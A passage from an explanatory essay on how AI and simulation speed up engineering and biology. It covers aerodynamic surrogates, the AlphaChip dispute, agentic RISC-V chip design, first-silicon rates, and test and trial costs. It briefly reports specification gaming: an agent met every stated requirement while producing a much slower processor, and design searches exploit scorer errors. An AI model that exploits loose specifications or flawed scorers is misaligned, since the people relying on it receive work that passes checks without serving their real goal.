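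Two of the surrogates were also tested on body types missing from their training data. One of them, Transolver, had an error of 0.15 on the ordinary test. When it was trained only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and estate cars, its error on notchbacks, which have a separate boot, was 0.17. When it was trained only on estates and notchbacks, its error on fastbacks was 0.49. The second training set was less than half the size of the first, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the unfamiliar shape from the effect of having less data.

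Nerrise and colleagues, at Siemens and Stanford, ran a harder test by applying surrogates trained on one collection of simulations to other, independent collections. Transolver's error was 0.042 on cars from the collection it was trained on. The table shows its errors on four other collections, first without adjustment and then after further training on ten simulations from the new collection. The last column shows the errors of the same network trained from scratch on only those ten simulations.

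| New collection | No adjustment | Adjusted with 10 simulations | Trained only on those 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-style cars | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Sport utility vehicles | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Simplified bodies (Ahmed) | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Simplified bodies (Windsor) | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Without further training on the new cars, Transolver did little better than predicting zero everywhere, and in two cases it did worse. The collections differed in wind speed, scale and simulator as well as car shape, so shape was not the only cause. Training on ten new simulations improved predictions a great deal, but the earlier training often added nothing. Across five surrogates, the retrained model predicted surface pressure or friction better than one trained from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Similarity between the new and old cars did not reliably predict when earlier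 training would help.

Adapting the Transolver surrogate to the production-style cars also raised its error on its original collection from 0.042 to 0.35. Mixing relevant old simulations into the new training data reduced this error to 0.096 without making the model less accurate on the new cars.

A surrogate that predicts pressure accurately may still estimate drag poorly, and drag is often what the designer wants. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so local errors may cancel or add up. Adjusting one surrogate to sport utility vehicles improved its predictions of both pressure and friction but nearly tripled its error in drag. CarBench does not test drag predictions. Its simulations use RANS, which relies on a turbulence model, so a surrogate that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any errors from that model.

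Engineers could handle these failures more easily if they knew which predictions to distrust. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) applies a statistical method that uses a surrogate's past errors to put a margin of error around each new prediction. The margin is dependable when the new car resembles those used to calculate it, but it may be far too narrow for an unusual design.

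This limit matters more when design is automated. Elrefaie and colleagues note that programs that generate new shapes already use surrogates in place of full simulators. A search for low drag will tend to find shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates, just as a search for better code can find faults in the program that scores it. Engineers can rerun the best candidates in the full simulator and add the results to the surrogate's training data. This takes hours per design, so they can correct the surrogate many times before anyone builds a model to test in a wind tunnel.

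### Where simulation remains poor

At a steep enough angle, air stops following the top of a wing and breaks away in large, unsteady swirls, which engineers call *separated flow*. When it spreads over much of the wing, the aircraft stalls and loses lift. RANS turbulence models predict smooth flow along a surface much better than separated flow. Early flight tests of the F/A-18E/F fighter revealed that the aircraft could roll without pilot input. According to a Boeing presentation (Anderson, 2012), the air was separating unevenly from the tops of the two wings. Boeing then used CFD to study the problem.

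Airliners encounter separated flow at low speed with their flaps extended. In *Performance Testing with High Productivity in a Low Speed Flight Reynolds Number*, Griffiths and Wright describe how engineers tested the 787 in this configuration in a European wind tunnel that could reproduce the Reynolds numbers of real flight. The engineers wanted the results early enough to influence the design.

More detailed simulation has begun to help. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), a collection of simulations for training surrogate models, uses wall-modelled large-eddy simulation to compute the flow around an aircraft with its flaps extended. With about 100 million cells, the simulation got the stall wrong. With 300 to 500 million cells, placed where an earlier run showed that the flow needed more detail, it came closer to measurements from a French wind tunnel. Engineers can reduce this weakness by using more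 computing power, but they still need wind-tunnel data to confirm that the extra detail improved accuracy.

Combustion adds chemistry to the turbulence. Fuel burns where swirls mix it with air, often in regions much smaller than a grid cell, so the program must approximate both the mixing and the reactions. Malik and Bushnell left combustion out of their assessment and said combustion models needed further research.

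Fracture and *fatigue*, the damage that builds up when a part bears a load again and again, are also hard to simulate because a crack may begin at a flaw too small for an inspector to find. Two parts made from the same drawing can therefore have different lifespans, and a simulator cannot predict the difference if nobody can measure the flaw. Contact between moving parts is similarly hard to simulate because friction depends on roughness, dirt and wear, which change as the surfaces rub together.

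In 2010 Kraft judged that simulation could not show that an engine would run reliably for hundreds of hours, restart at high altitude or survive hitting a bird. He reported that flight tests of a military aircraft revealed an average of ten structural flaws that ground tests and extensive simulation had missed. The worst cost up to $1 billion to fix and delayed the programme by a year or more. Computers have improved greatly since then, but limited computing power was only part of Kraft's explanation. Serious defects often appeared where two systems interacted, such as when the airflow shook a part of the structure, and engineers can miss such defects even with a good simulator for each system.

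### Combining many cheap runs with a few physical tests

Engineers usually begin with simple calculations that eliminate most designs, then run detailed simulations of the rest and physically test only one or two finalists. They can also use the results of a few tests to correct many simulations.

Suppose a car maker wants to know a car's average drag coefficient, a measure of drag that allows for size and speed, across all the winds the car will meet on the road. It simulates 1,000 randomly chosen wind conditions and measures another ten in a tunnel, running the simulator for those ten as well. It can then estimate the average as follows:

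average drag = average of the 1,000 simulated values + average of (measured value − simulated value) in the ten tests

If the simulated average is 0.300 and the measured values are on average 0.012 higher than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.312. The method works well when the gap between test and simulation varies less than the drag. If the drag typically varies by 0.030 from one wind to another and the gap by only 0.004, ten tunnel tests alone would give an average with a random error of about 0.0095. The combined estimate would have an error of about 0.0016, six times smaller, with the same ten tests.

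To compare designs, engineers need to know how the gap changes with the shape. If they are changing only a few dimensions, such as roof height and rear-window angle, they can fit a formula to it. But trying just two settings for each of ten dimensions gives 1,024 combinations, far more than a company would test physically. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) notes that traditional methods for combining cheap and expensive data work poorly with complex shapes, which is one reason engineers have turned to neural networks.

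Simulation can also correct the results of physical tests. A wind tunnel model is usually smaller than the real aircraft, so its Reynolds number is too low, and the tunnel walls and the model's support disturb the airflow. Engineers routinely use CFD to estimate these effects and adjust the measurements.

NASA combined wind tunnel tests and simulation for its Ares I rocket. The tunnels supplied most of the data, but they could not reproduce some flight conditions, including Reynolds numbers up to about a billion and the effects of the exhaust plume. Malik and Bushnell describe how engineers first checked their CFD against the tunnel data, compared three programs on selected cases, and then used two of them to fill the gaps. The engineers could extend the results beyond the tunnels' range with some confidence because the same laws of motion apply at higher Reynolds numbers, though the turbulence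 models might become less accurate. A surrogate model fitted only to the tunnel data would have had no such physical basis for extrapolating.

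## AI in chip design and other computer-based engineering

Digital chip design is the strongest example for the claim that AI will speed up engineering. A digital circuit treats each voltage as a 0 or a 1, so a simulator can compute exactly how the logic will respond to a given input.

Software can also estimate a chip's physical properties before a foundry makes it. The foundry gives its customers the size, power use and switching time of each standard cell. To find the highest safe clock speed, a program adds up the delays along every route a signal can take between one tick of the clock and the next. The slowest route, the *critical path*, sets the limit. A clock running at 1.6 gigahertz leaves 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) between ticks. If the signal on the critical path needs 676 picoseconds, the engineers must shorten that path or slow the clock to 1.48 gigahertz. They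 estimate area and power in a similar way, although power also depends on the software the chip will run. An AI system can therefore estimate its design's speed, size and power use without waiting for a factory to make the chip.

### How AlphaChip places a chip's components

During floorplanning, engineers decide where to put a chip's *macros*, large ready-made blocks that often hold memory. A poor arrangement leads to long wires, which slow the chip and waste power. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Google's method for learning to place macros. Google published it in *Nature* in 2021 and now calls it AlphaChip. It works as follows:

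1. Software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square.
3. A simpler program positions the clusters, pulling connected ones together.
4. A scoring program rates the layout, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make good layouts more likely.

The score is a proxy for the qualities of the finished chip, which engineers know only after other software has routed all the wires. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

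proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density rises when components crowd together, and congestion rises when too many wires need the same space. A lower cost is better.

Google's *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours AlphaChip could produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on every important measure. The human layouts in the 2020 comparison had taken a production team several weeks. According to Google, AlphaChip's main advantage is that it can be pre-trained on earlier designs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a public processor design, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

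Google also uses AlphaChip's layouts in chips that it manufactures. Goldie and her co-authors, who helped develop the method, report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips used 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts. In an internal test in 2020, engineers compared layouts of 20 blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

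### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics argue that Google compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. One alternative is *simulated annealing*, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To escape from mediocre layouts early on, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, but it keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. In 2022 a second group at Google claimed in a paper that a well-built version of this method beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper after an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its claims. In a 2023 conference paper, Cheng, Kahng and their team at the University of California, San Diego, reached a conclusion similar to the second Google group's.

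Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the two critical studies in a 2024 article, where he also accused Google's researchers of questionable research practices. Goldie and colleagues deny this. They object that Markov did not disclose co-writing the unpublished Google study or working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They say *Nature* investigated the concerns, had the paper reviewed again, and let it stand with an addendum.

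Google's technical objections to the 2023 conference paper were stronger than its complaints about Markov's conduct. The San Diego team did not pre-train AlphaChip on earlier designs. They used 26 programs to collect its training experience, compared with Google's 512, and half as many graphics processors as Google. They also stopped some training runs early and tested AlphaChip on designs for older manufacturing processes.

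Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the work to answer these objections, in a study covering events up to November 2025. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, used 256 data-collection programs, doubled the recommended training length and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. On Google's public version of Ariane, their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, which suggests that they ran the method correctly. Simulated annealing reached 0.750 with much less computing.

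They also tested three open designs in three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip's layouts had smaller timing violations in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts produced better finished layouts than AlphaChip in five of six cases. The table gives the results for one of these designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in a 45-nanometre process. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late, summed over all paths that miss their clock deadline. Lower is better in every column.

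| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Timing shortfall | Power | Time to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 4.57 W | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 4.51 W | 11 hours |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 4.43 W | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 4.47 W | under 12 hours |

The human experts had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and annealing had the reverse. The proxy also predicted final results poorly in another test. Cheng and colleagues compared how the proxy ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with how the final results ranked them, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for the timing shortfall.

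Goldie and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this analysis for leaving out layouts with a high proxy cost. They have a point, because a score can weed out terrible layouts even if it cannot rank good ones. But a strong search mostly compares layouts that already score well, so it depends on ranking those correctly. Chip designers at least discover the problem before manufacturing anything, by routing the finished layout and computing its timing.

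The two sides disagree about whether practice helps. Cheng and colleagues found that a practised network learned Ariane no faster than an unpractised one, contrary to Google's result. But practice allowed AlphaChip to finish a larger design, with 532 macros, on which the unpractised network failed. The two sides also disagree about whether public designs resemble the secret ones Google cares about. Each says the other has withheld files needed to check its results. According to the San Diego team, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of Google's claims by November 2025. Google replies that a separate team inside the company reproduced them.

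The San Diego tests also don't settle how good Google's current tool is. The researchers wanted to test the original claims, so they left out a newer version that combines AlphaChip with another placement program. Google's production record is good evidence that AlphaChip makes layouts engineers are willing to put into expensive chips, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is better than a good engineer or a good conventional program.

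### Agents that go from a specification to a layout

AlphaChip handles one step of physical design. Newer systems attempt the whole process by using language models to operate ordinary design software. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent from the company Verkor that received 219 words of instructions and produced finished processor layouts in 12 hours without further human help.

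The agent was instructed to design a simple processor core that uses RISC-V, a publicly available instruction set, and starts instructions one at a time, in order. The core had to run at 1.6 gigahertz and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, while scoring as high as possible on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The agent also had manuals, a set of open-source design programs, and Spike, a simulator that shows what a correct RISC-V processor should do with any program.

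The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote the code and a testbench for each part of the processor, and fixed the part until it passed. Next it ran test programs on the complete design and compared every result with Spike's. In one test, the processor stored the third value in register 5 instead of register 2. The agent traced the mistake to a jump instruction. The processor should have discarded the instructions it had already fetched from after the jump, but it executed them. Once the design matched Spike's results on all the test programs, the agent used timing reports to make it faster.

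These checks made up for some poor reasoning. The agent once assumed, as if it were writing software, that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter critical path, but the timing report showed otherwise. The agent also tried several complete designs instead of guessing which would be fastest, and settled on one that loses only one clock cycle when a program branches. Human engineers had used a similar arrangement in an early RISC processor.

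The best version reached 1.48 gigahertz and a CoreMark score of 3,261. Krishna and colleagues compare this with a low-power Intel laptop processor that they date to 2011. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because Intel sold a complete chip made with a much older process, while Verkor's score comes from a simulation of a core without its cache memory. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and Verkor did not report manufacturing a chip. Verkor says the core can run Linux but reported no test of this.

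People also had to know which limits to include in the instructions before the run. When the instructions left out the limit on clock ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor that still met every stated requirement. Verkor expects its system to cut the time to tape out the most complex chips from 18–36 months to 3–6, but it also says that experienced architects will still have to guide the work. Verkor sells the system, and a small core is weak evidence for its forecast. The company has since claimed a more specialised design in a follow-up paper, cited in *CHIA* (2026), about an agent that builds an accelerator for AI models in 80 hours.

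Other projects leave more decisions to people. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent writes a blueprint of a small processor, then uses it to write, test and correct the parts, while a human architect helps with debugging. The researchers recommend this partnership as the practical approach.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that start with a very simple RISC-V core and improve it. A person sets the goals at each stage, suggests directions such as running several instructions at once, approves the work and decides when to stop. The agents do the detailed design and testing. Their records list 115 simulations, 40 attempts to fit a design onto a reconfigurable chip, and four runs on a circuit board. The board runs physically measure the design's performance without the expense of making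 a custom chip, but they cannot show how a custom chip made from the same design would behave.

### A circuit board that people built

Circuit boards are a harder test of AI design because companies can have one made quickly and switch it on. In 2025, Quilter, which sells AI software for laying out boards, used its system to design a small computer with 843 components on two boards. Nijhawan (2026) reports that one engineer took the computer from a schematic, a diagram of how the parts connect, to a layout ready for manufacture in less than a week. The finished computer started Debian, a version of Linux, on the first attempt.

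PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week* reports that Quilter's software took 27 hours to complete 98% of the placement, routing and physics checks for a computer's circuit boards. An engineer then spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the result, about one-eleventh of the 428 hours professional designers had quoted for the same boards. The software learns by reinforcement, using physical calculations to judge its layouts.

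A working computer is better evidence than a layout file, but the speed-up is less certain. Quilter supplied all the figures for hours, and it compared its own result with a quotation rather than with a team that did the job. VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer that booted* notes that the boards follow a reference platform from NXP, the maker of the processor, so people had chosen a working architecture before the AI arranged it on a board.

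### How often a first chip works

Simulation doesn't catch every mistake in a chip design, so companies can rarely send a design to the foundry once and start selling the result. The software company Siemens and Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers about *first-silicon success*, when a project's first manufactured chip is good enough to go into production. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* from Verification Academy, Siemens' training site for engineers, found that 14% of projects achieved this in 2024, the lowest share in two decades. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) puts the share at 5%, and most respondents reported several rounds of manufacture.

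Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips and the rest on reconfigurable ones. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, and even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 14%, but a change in who answered might explain some of it.

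Comparisons with earlier decades are less reliable. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* states that Siemens found participants through industry mailing lists until 2022 and switched to a commercial sample provider in 2024, but the 2024 report describes sampling from industry lists. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits when chip companies worry about mistakes. The 5% figure is therefore imprecise, but even a much higher number would mean that most first chips need changes.

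A chip that fails on the first attempt may need only one fault fixed before production. But a re-spin is expensive, and Krishna and colleagues say that one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

### What gets past simulation

A simulator can be exactly right about every case it runs and still miss a design error, because there are too many cases to run. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers can prove mathematically that an adder is correct, but they can't prove it for a whole processor together with all the software that people will run on it.

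Tests may also check the wrong thing because the specification omits a requirement, as Verkor's did when it set no limit on clock ticks. Other faults arise from interactions between parts that different teams have tested separately. For example, software may switch on several parts of the chip at once, and the sudden demand for power may lower the voltage and slow the circuits, so that signals arrive late even though the logic is correct.

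The survey suggests that such faults are becoming more important. Logic errors remain a major cause of re-spins, but engineers also blame firmware (the software built into the chip), security, safety, power and timing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that pass every planned test and formal proof, and run their software on an emulator, but fail under real operating conditions. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found an especially sharp decline among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as car makers and cloud providers. The survey cannot show which of these changes lowered the success rate, since several happened together.

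An AI agent could help by writing more tests and looking for unusual combinations of events. A person or another system would still have to decide what the chip should do in each case.

### Faster work or better designs?

Most chip companies already use AI to check their designs. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of all participants in the 2026 survey used it for verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The most commonly reported benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging. First-silicon success still fell. Designs became more complicated over the same period, so AI may have prevented a larger fall, but it has not yet made first chips dependable.

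So far, the evidence that AI speeds up design work is stronger than the evidence that it produces better designs. Quilter's engineer did in a week what designers expected to take months, and Verkor's agent wrote and laid out a simple processor overnight, but experts could have made either design. Google's blind test is the best evidence that AI has beaten engineers at a part of chip design. However, outsiders cannot inspect it, and experts did better on the larger designs in the San Diego tests.

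Verification takes about half of a typical chip project's time, according to the 2026 survey, so an AI that did everything else instantly would only about double the project's speed. Larger gains would require shortening verification too, and that is where the missing cases and incomplete specifications cause problems.

Even these results may not apply to machines. Verkor's agent could compare its processor with Spike, which gives the right answer for every instruction. An agent designing a rocket engine would have no such reference for how the fuel burns or when a part will crack. It could still draw and analyse many designs quickly, but engineers would have to run more of them on a test stand.

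## What physical tests cost in engineering and biology

Physical tests differ enormously in cost and delay, within engineering as well as between engineering and biology.

### From a cent to tens of millions of dollars

Companies rarely put a price on a single computer test, but the computing time gives a rough idea of the cost. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that a full set of tests for a complex chip design, with tens of thousands of cases, can take thousands of core-hours. A core-hour is one hour's work by one processor core. If 20,000 cases take 4,000 core-hours, and each core-hour costs five cents, the average case takes 12 minutes on one core and costs one cent. At the same rate, an eight-hour airflow simulation on 1,000 cores costs $400. Software licences and engineers' pay would add to both figures.

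The University of Washington's *KWT Rate Guide 2024* (2024) lists $990 an hour for wind tunnel time outside a customer's contracted shift. At that rate, 100 hours would cost about $100,000, plus the cost of the model. Large tunnels that reproduce flight conditions are scarce. AIN's *Euro transonic, cryogenic wind tunnel in full swing* (2006) reports that one such tunnel in Europe could run for 2,400 hours a year. That is enough for 24 test campaigns of 100 hours each.

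Chip designers can save money by sharing a wafer and its photomasks with other customers. According to TSMC's *CyberShuttle* page, the chip maker offers shared runs on processes as advanced as 2 nanometres. Europractice, a service that books places on such runs, allows about four months from tape-out to shipment at 7 nanometres and three months at 16 in its *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026). For a 12-nanometre process from another foundry, Europractice charges €27,500 per square millimetre, with a minimum of four square millimetres, so the smallest trial chip costs €110,000. The minimum charge on an old 180-nanometre process is about €5,500.

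A company that needs its own masks on a leading process pays far more. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months. A larger figure, $725 million for a 2-nanometre chip, is an estimate of the full development cost rather than the price of a test. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that it applies to a large chip developed from scratch by a company with no earlier designs to reuse.

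Rocket companies rarely publish what it costs to test-fire an engine. A test lasts seconds or minutes, but engineers must first build the engine and mount it on a test stand.

Some biology experiments cost less than an hour of wind tunnel time. Malina (2025), in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, estimates that putting a gene for a fluorescent protein into *E. coli* costs under $100 in an equipped laboratory and takes a few days. More interesting experiments take at least a week. With mice, a full cycle is nearly impossible in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Malina also mentions a company that guarantees binding results in three weeks, but gives no price. The measurement is quick, so most of that time is presumably spent making the proteins and waiting in a queue.

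Trials in people cost thousands of times more. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated trial costs from contracts that drug companies negotiated for trials between 2000 and 2018. The average Phase III trial enrolled 630 patients at $53,180 each, or about $34 million in 2018 dollars. Calculated the same way, the cost is about $14 million for a Phase II trial and $4 million for a Phase I trial. Developers usually run several trials in a phase, so Phase III as a whole averaged $89 million, ranging from $31 million for drugs for the urinary and reproductive system to $214 million for pain and anaesthesia drugs.

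Other estimates vary widely. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* (2024) cites typical costs of $19 million to $200 million for one Phase III trial. Phase I can cost much less. *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* (2018) surveyed six small companies that had completed Phase I. Two had spent less than €1 million, and one had spent €10–15 million.

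The table collects these figures. The trial delays are Sertkaya and colleagues' averages for a whole phase, with the range across disease areas in brackets.

| Test | Cost of one test | Delay to a result | How many at once | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software test of a chip design | about 1 cent | minutes | tens of thousands | estimated from Wong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Airflow simulation | about $400 | up to 8 hours | as many as the computers allow | estimated from Mani and Dorgan, 2023 |
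| Wind-tunnel campaign (100 hours) | about $100,000, plus the model | months, mostly to make the model | one per tunnel | University of Washington, 2024; delay from Ball, 2003 |
| Trial chip | €110,000 (shared, 12 nm) to tens of millions of dollars (own masks, leading process) | 3–6 months | many designs on a shared wafer | Europractice, 2026; Taipei Times, 2025 |
| Rocket-engine firing | rarely published | seconds to minutes, after preparation | one per test stand | no dated figure |
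| Binding assay | varies with the method | 3 weeks from order | up to many thousands in a pooled experiment | Malina, 2025; Owl Posting |
| Cell experiment | under $100 for a simple one | days to weeks | hundreds on one plate | Malina, 2025 |
| Mouse study | $1,000 or more | 2–4 weeks or more | limited by cages and staff | Malina, 2025 |
| Phase I trial | about $4 million | 28 months (12–32) | about 51 people per trial | Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024 |
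| Phase II trial | about $14 million | 34 months (26–40) | about 235 people per trial | Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024 |
| Phase III trial | about $34 million; other estimates $19–200 million | 38 months (33–58) | about 630 people per trial | Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024 |

The 28-month average for Phase I is longer than the "several months" in the FDA's public guide, partly because it covers the whole phase, which usually includes two trials. Phase I took less than 20 months in seven of the 13 disease areas, and three of the six antibiotic companies finished it within a year.

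Sertkaya and colleagues put the average time from the start of preclinical work to approval at 117 months, just under ten years. The FDA's review accounts for 16 of those months. The total is less than the sum of the individual phases because one phase often starts before the previous one ends.

Delay also costs money, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that an approved drug costs $173 million in direct spending, or $516 million including the drugs that failed. Adding an 11% yearly return raises the total to $879 million. The effect is largest for preclinical work, the earliest stage, where the cost including failures grows from about $139 million to $353 million by the time a drug is approved. The preclinical figures are the least certain, because the researchers had little direct data and borrowed a ratio from an earlier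 study.

### How delay limits successive rounds

If each round of testing takes time *d*, a team can complete at most *T/d* successive rounds in a period *T*, however many tests it runs in each round. The third column below gives this limit for ten years. The last column gives the limit if people also take a month after each round to study the results and prepare the next design.

| Test | Delay | Most rounds in ten years | With a month of redesign each time |
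|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 hour | 87,600 | 119 |
| Chip run | 3 months | 40 | 30 |
| Patient trial | 2 years | 5 | 4 |

An AI that did the redesign instantly would allow hundreds of times more rounds of simulation, but only one more trial.

A team can sometimes replace successive rounds with parallel tests, but the number of tests grows very quickly. Suppose a project involves five choices in a row, each with ten options, and the team must test all ten to find the right one. Making one choice at a time takes five rounds and 50 tests. To finish in one round, the team would have to test every combination of the five choices, which is 100,000 tests. A laboratory that can measure 100,000 molecules in one pooled experiment may find that worthwhile. If each test were a two-year Phase II trial costing $14 million, the five rounds would take ten years and cost $700 million, while the single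 round would cost $1.4 trillion and need more than 23 million patients.

Good judgement would make the single round much smaller. If an AI could reliably narrow each of the five choices from ten options to two, only 32 combinations would remain. But it would need good grounds for rejecting the other eight, and in biology those grounds often come from earlier experiments.

Booking rules can make a round much longer than the test itself. In Europractice's 2026 schedule, a 16-nanometre design taped out on 2 February should come back as chips on 1 May, but the deadline for reserving a place on the August run is 27 April, four days earlier. A team that wants to see its chips before booking again has to wait for the October run, so its cycle lasts eight months and it gets 15 rounds in ten years instead of 40. The team could book a place on the June run in February, before it has any results, but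 it would then have only four weeks to test the first chips and correct the design.

Companies can also release designs faster than they learn from them. Euronext carried a 2026 report that Meta plans to launch an AI chip about every six months through 2027, while other firms typically take a year or more. Manufacturing alone takes much of the six months between launches, so Meta's engineers probably have to design a good part of each chip before they know how the previous one performs.

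### Which delays money can shorten

A wafer spends months in a factory partly because it waits for machines, and no law of physics requires the process to take that long. *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (TechNode, 2025) notes that customers can already pay extra to go faster. The Japanese foundry Rapidus aims for a much larger improvement, cutting the usual 120 days for a 2-nanometre wafer to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders, by processing every wafer individually (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). These figures are targets, since Rapidus had made only a test chip at that point and planned mass production for 2027.

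Biology has queues too. Malina complains that contract laboratories can take days just to quote a price, and that customers often struggle to find out where their samples are. Better service has already removed some of this waiting. One company sequences plasmids, small rings of DNA, overnight for $15 each. Malina thinks biologists accept too much delay as inevitable, and he is probably right about this kind of delay.

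Cell growth is hard to speed up, because buying more incubators doesn't make cells divide faster. Finding out why an experiment failed is also slow. Malina writes that when a culture fails to grow, each experiment may take days and rule out only one cause, whereas a programmer can start testing explanations within minutes.

Spending more to enroll extra patients can shorten some clinical trials. Suppose researchers need to see 100 heart attacks to compare two treatments, and 10% of patients have one each year. With 1,000 patients they must wait about a year, but with 10,000 they need only five or six weeks. This works if the drug acts quickly. If it prevents heart attacks only after three years of use, a larger trial ends sooner but misses the benefit. A larger trial also can't make dementia progress faster, or reveal side effects that appear in the fifth year of treatment any sooner.

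### Slow tests in engineering

Engineers face the same problem whenever damage builds up with age. Suppose a car maker heats a battery to speed up ageing and test whether it will last 15 years, assuming that every 10°C doubles the rate. At 30°C above the normal temperature, the battery would age eight times as fast, and the test would take less than two years. But if every 10°C increases the rate by only 50%, the same test covers little more than six years of normal use. Heat may also cause reactions that hardly occur at ordinary temperatures. The only sure way to check the assumption is to let some batteries age normally.

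Metal fatigue depends mainly on the number of loads a part bears, so engineers can shorten tests by applying the loads faster. A billion loads take more than three years at ten per second, but only 14 hours on an ultrasonic machine that applies 20,000 per second. The ultrasonic test works only on small samples. It can also heat the metal, and it leaves no time for the corrosion that weakens real parts over the years.

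Boeing first flew the 787 in December 2009 but didn't receive certification until August 2011. A company can divide the test flights among several aircraft, but its crews still have to find icing conditions and strong crosswinds. If they discover a flaw, engineers must redesign the part and repeat the affected tests.

Researchers can run many experiments a day on an existing fusion device, which heats gas until atomic nuclei join and release energy. But to learn how a much larger device behaves, they have to build it. Construction of ITER, an international fusion reactor in southern France, began in 2010 and is still unfinished, so ten years was not enough for even one round of building and testing at that scale. AI could design such a machine faster and perhaps make a smaller one work, but the final test would still have to wait until the machine was built.

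### Building prototypes to break them

Some engineers avoid long analysis by building prototypes quickly and expecting to lose a few. SpaceX flew early versions of its Starship rocket without people aboard. Several exploded, and the company used sensor data from the flights to change later vehicles. This approach makes sense when a lost prototype costs less than the months of analysis that might have saved it, and when the factory can supply another soon. But if the next rocket is nearly finished when the first explodes, engineers may have to wait until the one after to apply what they learned.

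An engineer can find an engine's pressure limit by raising the pressure until the engine bursts. Drug developers can't test patients this way, so in a Phase I trial, doctors raise the dose in small steps and stop if the side effects become too serious. Rocket companies also have duties to the public, but they can meet many of them by clearing the area and flying without a crew.

Biology would make the approach inefficient even without the ethical objection. Engineers can build a second engine almost identical to the first, change one part and see whether the fault disappears. Patients differ in their genes, age and other illnesses, and many get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. One patient's recovery or death is weak evidence about the drug, which is why a Phase III trial needs hundreds of people. Engineers can also cut open a failed engine. As Malina points out, biologists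 often cannot see what happens inside a living system without destroying the sample. They can destroy cells and mice, but they still have to work out whether a human patient would respond the same way.

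## What AI can compute in biology: molecules well, cells and bodies poorly

Biologists could skip some of these slow tests if a computer could predict the results. AI now predicts protein shapes well, and it is getting better at predicting whether a newly designed protein will attach to its target. It is much worse at predicting how a cell will respond to a drug, and worse still at predicting what will happen in a patient.

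### Why protein structure suited AI

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can attach to, so drug developers want to know it. Reading the order of the amino acids from a gene is quick, but measuring the folded shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years.

Biologists began pooling measured protein shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures. Each gave AI developers a sequence (the problem) and its shape (the answer).

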